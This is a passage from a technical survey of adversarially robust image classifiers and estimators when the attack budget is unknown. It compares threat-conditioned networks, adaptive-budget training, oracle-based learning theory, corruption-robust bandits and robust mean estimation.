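| Always 8/255 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 79.6 | 69.8 | 45.2 | 7.7 |

A defender who does not know the budget cannot obtain the headline result in the first row, because reaching 93.9% without an attack and 45.2% at 8/255 requires changing the input between the two cases. A selector could try to choose the input for each image, but an adversary with a budget of 8/255 who got the selector to choose 0 would reduce accuracy from 45.2% to 11.7%.

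Fixing the input at 8/255 requires no such knowledge. The network's worst regret is then 7.7 points, on unattacked images, which is higher than the 6.6 points of the specialist trained at 4/255. But it beats every specialist at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and its plain average is 73.1%, compared with 70.6% for the 4/255 specialist. If half the inputs are unattacked and the rest are spread evenly over the four attack sizes, its average is 78.5%, about one point above the best specialist.

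The fixed version is also 2 to 4 points more accurate than the specialist trained at 8/255 at every budget in the table. The same holds at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, which were not used in training and for which Hou and Liu set the input to 8/255. Training on several budgets therefore seems to help even when the input never changes after training. When the attack has size 4/255, setting the input to 8/255 gives accuracy 3.4 points higher than setting it to the true value, so the settings do not behave exactly like specialists for their own budgets.

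These advantages depend heavily on the attack. Under AutoAttack, the TCN's accuracy at 8/255 drops to 25.3%, while the specialist trained at 8/255 has 31.3%. Knowing the budget would not close this gap, because the TCN's input is already set to the true budget. The specialist trained at 4/255 has 26.8% accuracy at 8/255 and 88.5% ordinary accuracy, so it beats the TCN with its input fixed at 8/255 on both measures.

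The gap is larger with the wide network, where the TCN has 24.5% accuracy at 8/255 and the matching specialist has 37.5%. Even when it always receives the true budget as input, the wide TCN has a worst regret of 13.0 points under AutoAttack. The wide specialist trained at 4/255 has a worst regret of 6.0 points with no information about the attack.

Hou and Liu write that the TCN matches or surpasses the best specialist at every budget under all three of their attacks. But in their AutoAttack results, the best specialist beats the TCN at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 on both networks. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, the TCN's accuracy is also about 20 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, a larger drop than any specialist's, so PGD-20 probably misses an unusually large share of the TCN's failures.

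Results on other images are mixed even under PGD-20. The table compares the worst regret of the TCN, when it is always given the true budget as input, with that of the best single specialist, which does not need to know the budget.

| Images and network | TCN with the true budget | Best single specialist |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 0.8 | 5.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
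| CIFAR-100, wide | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide | 17.8 | 6.0 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the TCN does worse than one well-chosen specialist even though it is given the true budget. With ResNet-18, its ordinary accuracy is 55.0%, compared with 60.4% for the undefended network. The wide TCN keeps its ordinary accuracy but reaches only 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist. On the news articles, the TCN's worst regret is 3.5 points, slightly above the 3.2 points of the specialist trained at the highest threshold.

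The CIFAR-100 result for ResNet-18 also needs checking. The main results report 70.7% accuracy without an attack and 38.9% at 4/255, but the appendix reports results for four values of M, and none exceeds 68.7% without an attack or 34.5% at 4/255.

Hou and Liu acknowledge in their conclusion that the TCN "still requires the threat level as an input". They leave unknown threat levels to future work and suggest Bayesian inference or attack detection. Either would be a selector, which an adversary can try to mislead.

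### An earlier network with an adjustable trade-off

The idea of adjusting a robust network after training is older. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, proposed a network whose extra input is a weight λ between 0 and 1. Their method, OAT, trains with the loss

(1 − λ) · L_clean + λ · L_attacked,

where L_clean is the loss on the original image and L_attacked is the loss under an attack of 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training fixes λ beforehand and so, as *Sparse Mixture Once-for-all Adversarial Training for Efficient In-Situ Trade-Off* (2023) points out, commits the network to a single trade-off for a given attack strength. OAT instead draws λ at random for each example and gives it to the network, which scales and shifts its channels in much the same way as the TCN.

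OAT's input, λ, describes how common attacks are, while the TCN's input describes how large they are. OAT's loss is the average loss when a fraction λ of images face an attack of 8/255 and the rest face none. A defender might be able to estimate λ from past experience without knowing which images have been altered. That makes λ easier to set than the TCN's input, although the estimate could become outdated as soon as the adversary changes its behaviour.

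The first version of OAT did not work well. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 barely changed accuracy under attack, which stayed between 61.8% and 62.6%, and ordinary accuracy stayed below 94%. Wang and colleagues traced this to batch normalization, which needs different statistics for unattacked and attacked images, as in MultiBN. They added a second set of normalization layers, using one set for λ = 0 and the other for all larger values.

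With this change, one network could range from 94.4% ordinary accuracy and 62.2% accuracy under attack to 97.1% ordinary accuracy and 37.3% under attack. These results were close to those of networks trained separately for each λ, and sometimes better. OAT also worked at values of λ not used in training.

For a defender who has to pick one setting on SVHN, the easy choice is the most robust one, which is 2.6 points less accurate than the setting at the other end of the range without an attack but 24.8 points more accurate under attack. However, Wang and colleagues tested only attacks of 8/255, so their results do not show what happens at smaller budgets. OAT's figures under attack may also be too high, because the strongest attack they used was PGD with 20 steps, and AutoAttack greatly lowered the TCN's accuracy.

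### A different budget for each training example

Another group of methods varies the training budget from one example to the next, according to how close each example lies to the boundary between two classes. These methods set the budgets during training, usually using the correct labels, and do not infer the adversary's budget. Like any specialist, the finished network is a single fixed classifier that receives only the image.

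Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue that a budget shared by all images is too large for some and too small for others. In their example, a training image of a bird has images of deer within 8/255 of it, so forcing the network to answer "bird" throughout that region would make it misclassify those deer. An image far from any other class could tolerate a much larger budget.

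One method keeps a separate budget εᵢ for each training image. After initial training with a common budget, it regularly attacks each image with a slightly larger budget, εᵢ + γ. If the network still gives the correct label, the method raises the image's budget towards εᵢ + γ. If not, it attacks again at εᵢ, and lowers the budget towards εᵢ − γ if that attack succeeds. Images that the network misclassifies even without an attack enter training unaltered.

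Compared with training at 8/255, this raised ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 from 83.2% to 87.3% and lowered accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 42.4% to 41.2%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy rose by 8.8 points and accuracy under attack fell by 2.8. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and two random starts, which is far more thorough than PGD-20 but still only one kind of attack.

Training at a smaller common budget would also raise ordinary accuracy, so a comparison with 8/255 alone is weak evidence for the method. Balaji and colleagues therefore trained CIFAR networks at every common budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and their method had a better combination of ordinary and robust accuracy than all of these networks. They also report that, under small attacks, it was only slightly less accurate than a network trained at 2/255.

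Their ImageNet results cover a wider range of test budgets. The table gives ResNet-50 accuracies in per cent, budgets in units of 1/255, and regrets relative to the first two networks.

| Training | No attack | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.3 |
| Common budget, 16/255 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 | 24.8 |
| Budget per image | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 | 13.1 |

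Adapting the budget nearly halves the worst regret, but it does so by favouring smaller attacks rather than by improving the network at every budget. A network trained at a common budget of 8/255 might have done as well, but the comparison does not include one. The attack also had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is much harder than producing any wrong label when there are 1,000 classes. If any wrong label had counted, all the accuracies under attack would probably be lower.

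*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proposes Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which is more clearly connected to the unknown budget. The margin of an input is the size of the smallest change that makes the network wrong, or zero if the network is already wrong. For correctly classified images, MMA training tries to increase the margin up to a maximum d_max. It runs an attack, searches along the attack's direction for the point where the predicted label changes, and trains the network on the image at that point. For misclassified images, it minimises the ordinary loss.

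Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs with a margin larger than ε. The average margin, with each margin capped at d_max, therefore equals the area under the robust accuracy curve from 0 to d_max. So MMA training has roughly the same objective as training with random budgets drawn uniformly from that range, but it does not need to sample budgets. The designer still has to choose d_max, although Ding and colleagues report that the result is not sensitive to this choice. They also report that, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, MMA training gives higher average accuracy over a range of attack sizes than adversarial training with a fixed budget, and performs about as well as ensembles of fixed-budget networks.

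Yang and Xu, in *One Size Does NOT Fit All*, use a second classifier, trained only on unattacked images, to judge whether an altered training image has crossed too far into another class. Let sᵢ be the probability that this classifier gives to its most likely label minus the probability it gives to the correct one. The budget for the next pass through the data is

min{ε, (ρ/sᵢ) · εᵢ},

where εᵢ is the current budget, ε is a common upper limit and ρ is the permitted overshoot. Suppose ρ = 0.2. If the classifier gives an altered bird a probability of 0.55 for "deer" and 0.15 for "bird", then sᵢ = 0.4 and the budget halves. If the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.35, the budget doubles, unless it reaches the limit first. During training, ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.3, so the attacks become stronger towards the end.

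This method, Data-Adaptive Adversarial Training, has the most convincing results of the group because Yang and Xu tested it with AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and a budget of about 8/255, ordinary accuracy rose from 84.7% to 88.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 43.7% to 44.3%. On SVHN, both figures rose by just over a point. Adding the method to TRADES and MART raised ordinary accuracy by 1.3 to 3.2 points in all four cases, while accuracy under AutoAttack changed by less than a point.

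The upper limit ε still works much like a tuned budget. When Yang and Xu raised it by a quarter on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 48.9% to 51.7% and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.3% to 86.9%. They ran the main comparisons at only one attack size, so the regret at smaller budgets is unknown.

The training budget can also depend on the state of the whole network. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, limit the loss that the attack may cause, so the size of the change adjusts as the network becomes more robust. They report that this reduces robust overfitting, the decline in robustness on new images during long training. Here too, the budget does not depend on the adversary the network will face.

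Two preprints from 2025 report larger gains, but there are good reasons to doubt them. *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling* (Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues, 2025) sets each image's budget to a minimum plus an amount that grows with three signs of vulnerability: a steep loss, an unconfident prediction, and answers that vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Images near a class boundary therefore get larger budgets, the opposite of what Balaji and colleagues and Yang and Xu recommend. The preprint reports that, for a wide network on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 44.8% to 53.1% and ordinary accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

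The follow-up, *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training* (Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), replaces the fixed formula with a small trained network and reports 53.3%. It compares this with 50.8% for a fixed formula of the same kind, but the first preprint reported 53.1% for its own. Learning the formula gains only 0.2 percentage points over that earlier figure.

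The follow-up's training objective is also flawed because it adjusts the budgets to minimise the loss under attack, which is easiest to do by making every budget as small as possible. Nothing in the objective as written prevents this. Both preprints also list the wrong authors for Instance Adaptive Adversarial Training and MMA training, the two methods they are meant to improve. Their results need independent replication before a defender relies on them.

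## What attack access and feedback make possible

Hou and Liu's network works best when someone supplies the budget, which its training data doesn't contain. The votes, selectors and training methods described so far use labelled examples and simulated attacks at budgets the designer chose, and get no information from the real adversary. Some defenders also have a tool or a team that attacks the classifier, or receive feedback after each decision.

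### An unknown budget from a known family

Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, study a learner who knows a family of possible adversaries but not which one it faces. Each adversary can turn an input x into any member of a set u(x). The learner sees labelled, unaltered examples and aims for a robust error close to the lowest that any classifier in a given class achieves against the true adversary.

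A family of adversaries is ordered if, for any two of them, one can change a candidate's answer wherever the other can. Balls of different radii around x form an ordered family, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. Changes to at most k features, for different values of k, also form an ordered family.

If some candidate classifier has zero robust error against the true adversary, the learner can choose a robust classifier from labelled examples alone. It looks for the largest budget at which some candidate classifies every training example correctly under every allowed change. The true budget cannot be larger, because some candidate makes no errors at the true budget. Suppose one class is always at −3 on a line and the other at 3, the candidates are thresholds, and the budget is the distance the adversary can move a point. A threshold at 0 classifies every point correctly at any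 budget below 3, and no threshold does so at a budget above 3, so the learner can choose 0 without knowing the budget.

Lechner and colleagues extend this rule to new inputs by applying it to many small parts of the training data and combining the resulting classifiers by a vote. The number of examples they need grows like d·2^d, where d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. This factor is 2 for thresholds, which have d = 1, and about 21 million for d = 20.

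The unknown budget causes no regret here, because a classifier with no errors at the largest budget has none at smaller ones. Real image classifiers are far from error-free under attack. The best CIFAR-10 specialist in Hou and Liu's tables has 57% error at 8/255.

Without a perfectly robust candidate, labelled examples are not enough, even for an ordered family. Lechner and colleagues prove this with a three-point example. A quarter of unaltered inputs are at x₁ and belong to class 1, the other three quarters are at x₃ and belong to class 0, and none are at x₂. An adversary with the smaller budget can move x₁ to x₂, and one with the larger budget can also move x₃ to x₂. If the points are at 0, 1 and 2.5 on a line, these budgets are radii of 1 and 1.5. The two candidates both classify x₁ and x₃ correctly and differ only at x₂. The table gives their robust errors.

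| Answer at x₂ | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 0% | 75% |
| Class 0 | 25% | 25% |

Answering class 1 has a regret of 50 points at the larger budget, and answering class 0 has a regret of 25 points at the smaller one. More examples would not help, since a learner who knew the distribution exactly would face the same choice.

### Asking an attack oracle

A perfect attack oracle can resolve the uncertainty about the budget. The learner submits a classifier and an input, and the oracle either returns an allowed corruption of the input that changes the classifier's answer or reports that none exists. In the three-point example, one query is enough. The learner submits the candidate that answers class 1 at x₂ and the input x₃. If the oracle returns x₂, the budget is the larger one and the learner should use the other candidate.

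Lechner and colleagues prove that an oracle makes learning possible for every ordered family and every class of finite VC dimension. Given m labelled examples, the learner lists every subset that some candidate can classify perfectly at some budget. For each subset, the learner records the largest such budget and a candidate that achieves it, then sorts the list by budget.

The learner takes the subset in the middle of the list and asks the oracle to attack that subset's candidate on each example. If every attack fails, the candidate is perfect on the subset at the true budget, so the true budget is at most the recorded budget. If an attack succeeds, the true budget must be larger, because the candidate withstands attacks at the recorded budget. Either result rules out half of the list. The list has at most 2^m entries, so the search takes about m rounds of at most m queries each.

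The search identifies the subsets that some candidate can classify perfectly at the true budget. The learner keeps the largest of them and trains on it as if a perfectly robust candidate existed. Nobody could run this procedure as written, because even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. It shows that the learner has enough information, but not how to compute the answer efficiently.

A defender with a handful of specialists can use an oracle much more simply, by submitting every specialist with every labelled test image and counting the failures. With five specialists and 10,000 images, by Hoeffding's inequality, all five measured errors are within 1.6 points of the true ones with 95% confidence, so the specialist with the lowest measured error has regret of at most 3.3 points.

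The oracle is hard to obtain. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that programming a perfect one requires specifying the allowed changes, and that searching them all is generally infeasible. This is a serious objection when the radius is unknown, because PGD needs a radius before it can run. A defender can use PGD to measure the error at 4/255 or at 8/255, but not to find out which applies. An oracle provides new information only if its limits match those of the real adversary. A hired team with the same time and tools as the expected malware authors might come close to matching them.

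### Declining to answer

Lechner and colleagues also consider classifiers that may abstain. Abstaining counts as correct on an altered input and as an error on an unaltered one. In the three-point example, a classifier that abstains at x₂ makes no errors at either budget, because only altered inputs appear there. Abstaining would not help in the earlier two-point example, because an altered 0 looks exactly like an unaltered 1.

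The general theorems on abstention require a perfectly robust candidate, so they do not overcome the obstacle in the three-point example. They do extend the positive result to families that are not ordered, such as balls of unknown radius under one of several distance measures. The learner trains one classifier for each measure and answers only when all of them agree. On unaltered inputs, the classifiers are rarely wrong, so they rarely disagree. Under attack, the learner can give a wrong answer only if every classifier gives it, and the classifier trained for the adversary's measure is rarely wrong.

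A system that can pass doubtful inputs to a person might work this way, but the adversary may be able to force it to abstain. In another example, the classes are again at −3 and 3, and the adversary can move each class by a different unknown distance. Without abstention, no finite number of oracle queries is enough, because only one exact threshold may work and the queries can only narrow down where it is. A learner that can abstain succeeds without an oracle, but its classifier abstains everywhere between −3 and 3.

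### When the learner knows no family

Montasser and colleagues assume no family of perturbation sets, so the adversary may turn x into anything in a set that the learner never sees. Their simplest method resembles adversarial training. An oracle attacks the current classifier on each training example, and the learner updates the classifier after every successful attack. The process stops when no attack succeeds in a full pass over the data.

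The number of updates depends on the Littlestone dimension of the candidate class. This dimension is defined for a learner who classifies inputs one at a time and sees the correct label after each answer, when some candidate is always right. It is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best such learner. For N candidates it is at most log₂ N, because the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have made no mistake so far, and every mistake rules out at least half of them. With 1,024 candidates, the learner makes at most ten mistakes.

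Montasser and colleagues show that, with a perfect oracle, a class is learnable against unknown adversaries exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. Thresholds on the real line are not learnable in this setting. Their Littlestone dimension is infinite because an opponent can keep halving the interval that contains the right threshold. They become learnable with an oracle if the family of possible perturbation sets is ordered, since their VC dimension is 1. Knowing what kind of change to expect is therefore an advantage, even when its size is unknown.

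The Littlestone dimension also limits the damage from a live attacker who knows the current classifier. If the learner sees the correct label after each answer and some candidate classifier is perfectly robust, the total number of successful attacks is at most this dimension, however long the attacker continues.

If no candidate is perfectly robust, a simple method with a perfect oracle guarantees only that robust error is at most about twice the best candidate's. That bound is useless if the best error is 57%, because twice that exceeds 100%. Montasser and colleagues' method can get close to the best error, but their bound on the number of queries is then exponential in the number of examples. If the attack tool is imperfect, their guarantee covers only future attacks by the same tool, and only if the tool does not adapt.

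### Corrupted rewards

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only the reward of the chosen action. Each action has a fixed average reward, which the learner has to discover. For example, an advertising system chooses which advertisement to show and earns money when someone clicks. A competitor might send bots that load the page and never click, making a good advertisement look bad.

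Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the adversary a total budget C that the learner does not know. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each round uses up an amount of the budget equal to the largest change to any action's reward. Regret in this field means the total reward of the best single action minus the learner's total, and is unrelated to an envelope of specialists.

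A standard method tries the actions in turn and drops an action once its average reward is clearly below another's. Over T rounds without corruption, it loses about (log T)/Δ for each inferior action, where Δ is the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's. But it decides from relatively few early rounds, so an adversary who corrupts about log T of them can make it permanently drop the best action.

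A learner who knew the corruption budget C could allow for an extra error of C/n in every average of n rewards. This would be safe, but the guaranteed bound on the loss would grow with C even if nobody corrupted anything. Similarly, a classifier tuned for too large a budget loses accuracy on uncorrupted data.

Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running about log₂ T copies of the method together. In each round, the learner draws copy ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and only that copy chooses an action and sees the reward. Copy 1 handles about half the rounds, so if C = 100, it receives about 50 units of corruption on average. Copy 4 receives about 6, and copy 7 less than 1.

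The rarely used copies are therefore the robust ones, but they are also slow. Copy 7, for example, gets only one round in 128. All the copies make the same small allowance for corruption, so none of them needs the value of C. Whatever C is, some copy runs just rarely enough that the corruption barely affects it.

When a copy drops an action, the learner also removes it from all the faster copies, so copy 7 can correct the mistakes of copies 1 to 6. Ignoring logarithms, a slow copy must try an inferior action about 1/Δ² times before dropping it. Because this copy runs in only about one round in C, the faster copies may choose the same action about C/Δ² times before then. Each choice loses Δ, so the total loss is about C/Δ.

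The full bound also includes a factor of K for the number of actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

Σ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T) · log(KT/δ) / Δ(a),

where the sum is over the inferior actions a and Δ(a) is the gap for action a. For C = 0, this is only a factor of log T worse than the standard bound. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that the linear growth in C is necessary for any algorithm that keeps its regret near log T/Δ without corruption. Such an algorithm rarely tries an action that looks inferior, so an adversary who makes the best action look inferior early on can mislead it for a long time.

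### An attacker who sees the choice first

The random draw protects the learner only if the adversary has to choose its corruptions before the draw. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who sees the chosen action and its reward before deciding what the learner will observe. This attacker can make the best action look bad by using its budget only in rounds where the learner chooses that action, while an adversary who must commit first would have to corrupt the action's reward in every round.

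Even a learner who knows C can then lose an amount of order KC. Suppose one action gives a small reward r and the others give none. The attacker can report 0 for the rewarding action about C/r times before using up the budget. The learner may have to try most of the K actions that often before seeing any reward. This takes about KC/r rounds, and the learner loses r in most of them, for a total of order KC. The elimination method with an allowance for C has a matching bound, KC plus the usual log T/Δ for each inferior action.

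An attack can do much more damage if the learner does not know C. Wang and colleagues build on an earlier result that an attack budget about the size of an algorithm's unattacked regret can make its regret grow in proportion to T. The attacker makes the best action look worse than the next best. An algorithm that is good at avoiding bad actions then rarely chooses the best one, so the attack needs only a small budget. An algorithm whose unattacked regret is only about log T therefore fails against a budget of about log T. If it accepts regret of √T instead, the attacker may need a budget of about √T.

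One algorithm first assumes a large budget, then assumes a smaller one in each new phase and makes each phase twice as long as the last. Once the assumed budget falls below the true one, the algorithm may drop the best action, but the remaining actions are still fairly good. With K actions, T rounds and a true budget of C, its regret is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithms. Another algorithm runs copies tuned to budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and learns which copy earns the most. Its expected regret is of order √(KC)·T^(2/3).

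The table gives these bounds for 10 actions and a million rounds. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between the bounds is meaningful. The learner can lose at most 1,000,000.

| Total attack C | C known | C unknown, phases | C unknown, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,300 | 4,200 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 4,200 | 103,000 | 316,000 |
| 300 | 6,200 | 903,000 | 548,000 |

An attack of only 300 units over a million rounds leaves a learner who does not know C with almost no guarantee. Not knowing C matters much less when the adversary commits first. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm for that case that does not need C. According to Wang and colleagues, corruption adds only about KC to its regret, or 3,000 in the last row.

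### Estimating a mean from partly corrupted data

An adversary who alters training data presents a similar problem. Splitting the training examples among several classifiers that vote on each prediction has produced robustness certificates. When estimating a single quantity such as a mean, a defender who doesn't know the corrupted fraction can do nearly as well as one who does.

Many robust estimators must be given an assumed fraction β of corrupt samples. If the true fraction α is at most β, the error is at most f(β), a known function that grows with β. If α is larger, the error can be arbitrarily large. In *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022), Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar run the estimator for a geometric sequence of fractions and choose the smallest β whose estimate is within f(β) + f(β′) of the estimate for every larger fraction β′ in the sequence.

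Suppose f(β) = β, and the estimates are as follows.

| Assumed fraction | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 5.30 | 5.10 | 5.05 | 5.60 |

The estimates for the fractions 0.05 and 0.1 differ by 0.55, more than the permitted 0.15, so the method rejects 0.05. The estimate for 0.1 is close enough to both estimates for larger fractions, so the method returns 5.05.

This works because every estimate that assumes a fraction of at least α is close to the truth. If α is in the series, its estimate passes the test, so the chosen β is at most α. The chosen estimate is within f(β) + f(α) ≤ 2f(α) of the estimate for α, which is within f(α) of the truth, so the total error is at most 3f(α). Jain and colleagues reduce the factor from 3 to 2 with a more demanding calculation and prove that no method of this kind can do better.

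The method requires a known error function, and it can fail when both the fraction of corrupt data and the spread of the genuine data are unknown. Suppose 90% of the data are at 0 and 10% are at 21. If the values at 21 are corrupt, the genuine data have no spread and the true mean is 0, but if all the data are genuine, the true mean is 2.1. No estimate is within 1 of both means.

Some estimators are not very sensitive to the assumed fraction of corrupt data. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested estimators on data that were 20% corrupt, varying the assumed fraction from 1% to 46%. Most performed almost identically across that range, but one did worse when the assumed fraction was too low.

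Comparing estimates does not work directly for labels. Two good estimates of a mean are close to each other, so a distant one is suspect, but two labels are either the same or different. Test-time attacks also do not change the training data, so comparing classifiers on that data cannot reveal the budget.

### Why a margin of error costs more

Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, show that it is much harder to state how accurate such an estimate is. They consider n observations from a normal distribution with variance 1, in which a fraction ε of the data comes from some other, arbitrary distribution. The error of the median is of order 1/√n + ε, whether or not anyone knows ε. An analyst who knows ε can therefore report an interval of about that length. If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the best possible length is of order

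1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

This applies even to perfectly clean data, for which the length is of order 1/√(log n). Halving the length takes about n⁴ observations, compared with only 4n for an analyst who knows the data are clean.

Clean data with mean 0 look much like data with a slightly larger mean θ in which the corrupt 5% offsets the shift. At a value x, the shifted density is about e^(θx) times the original, and the corruption can hide a ratio of up to 1/0.95. The two cases therefore look the same wherever θx is below about 0.05. The largest of n observations is usually around √(2 log n), so n observations are not enough to rule out shifts of order 1/√(log n).

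Luo and Gao's interval achieves this rate but is too wide to be useful at realistic sample sizes. For 10,000 clean observations and 95% coverage, their formula gives a margin of about ±0.62, compared with about ±0.16 for the simple interval around the median that assumes the full 5% corruption. With a million observations, the margins are ±0.45 and ±0.13. The simple interval is therefore the better choice for an analyst who trusts the 5% limit.

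In *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) find a similar penalty for means with many coordinates. They also show that a broad class of efficient algorithms cannot achieve the best possible size for the confidence sets, although efficient algorithms can estimate the mean itself without knowing ε.

The loss from not knowing ε differs in other problems. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) considers a weaker adversary, who can shift some observations but not control their measurement noise, and finds a loss that is only polynomial in n. For linear regression with corrupted noise, *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) obtains intervals of the same order of length as if ε were known. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*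 (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) proves that in a model of random networks with corrupted nodes, intervals cannot adapt to an unknown ε at all.

A defender who doesn't know the adversary's test-time budget faces a similar gap, because the accuracy of even the specialist with the smallest worst-case regret depends on the true budget.

### What a deployed classifier has

A deployed classifier usually receives an input without a label and must classify it immediately. It has no oracle for the real adversary and receives no reward, so most of these guarantees do not apply. The defender can often use an attack tool such as PGD to measure regrets, but not to find the true budget.

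Past attacks may provide some evidence of the adversary's budget. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative model on altered data and uses it to define the set of changes for robust training. This would help against alterations like those already collected, but an adversary could go beyond them.

Some defenders also get labels later, when users report spam or analysts examine suspicious files. Montasser and colleagues' limit on successful attacks assumes that the defender gets each label before the next input. If the defender updates the classifier only once every 1,000 inputs, an attacker can repeat a successful attack until the next update, so a limit of ten successes could become 10,000.

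Delayed labels also leave the budget ambiguous. Suppose the error of the specialist trained at 4/255 rises from 11.5% to 20%. Either attacks of 8/255 on 16% of the images or attacks of 2/255 on 86% of them would explain the rise. According to Hou and Liu's figures, the specialist trained at 1/255 would be the best of the five in the first case, and the one trained at 2/255 would be the best in the second. The defender needs some of the original images as well as the labels to tell these cases apart.

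Comparing all the specialists on past inputs once the labels arrive would be unfair, because the adversary altered those inputs to fool the specialist in use. The others will look more robust than if the adversary had targeted them. A fair test requires deploying each specialist for a while and counting its errors, which makes the choice a bandit problem. However, the bandit guarantees assume that average rewards are fixed apart from a limited amount of corruption, and each specialist's average error may change as the adversary learns to attack it.
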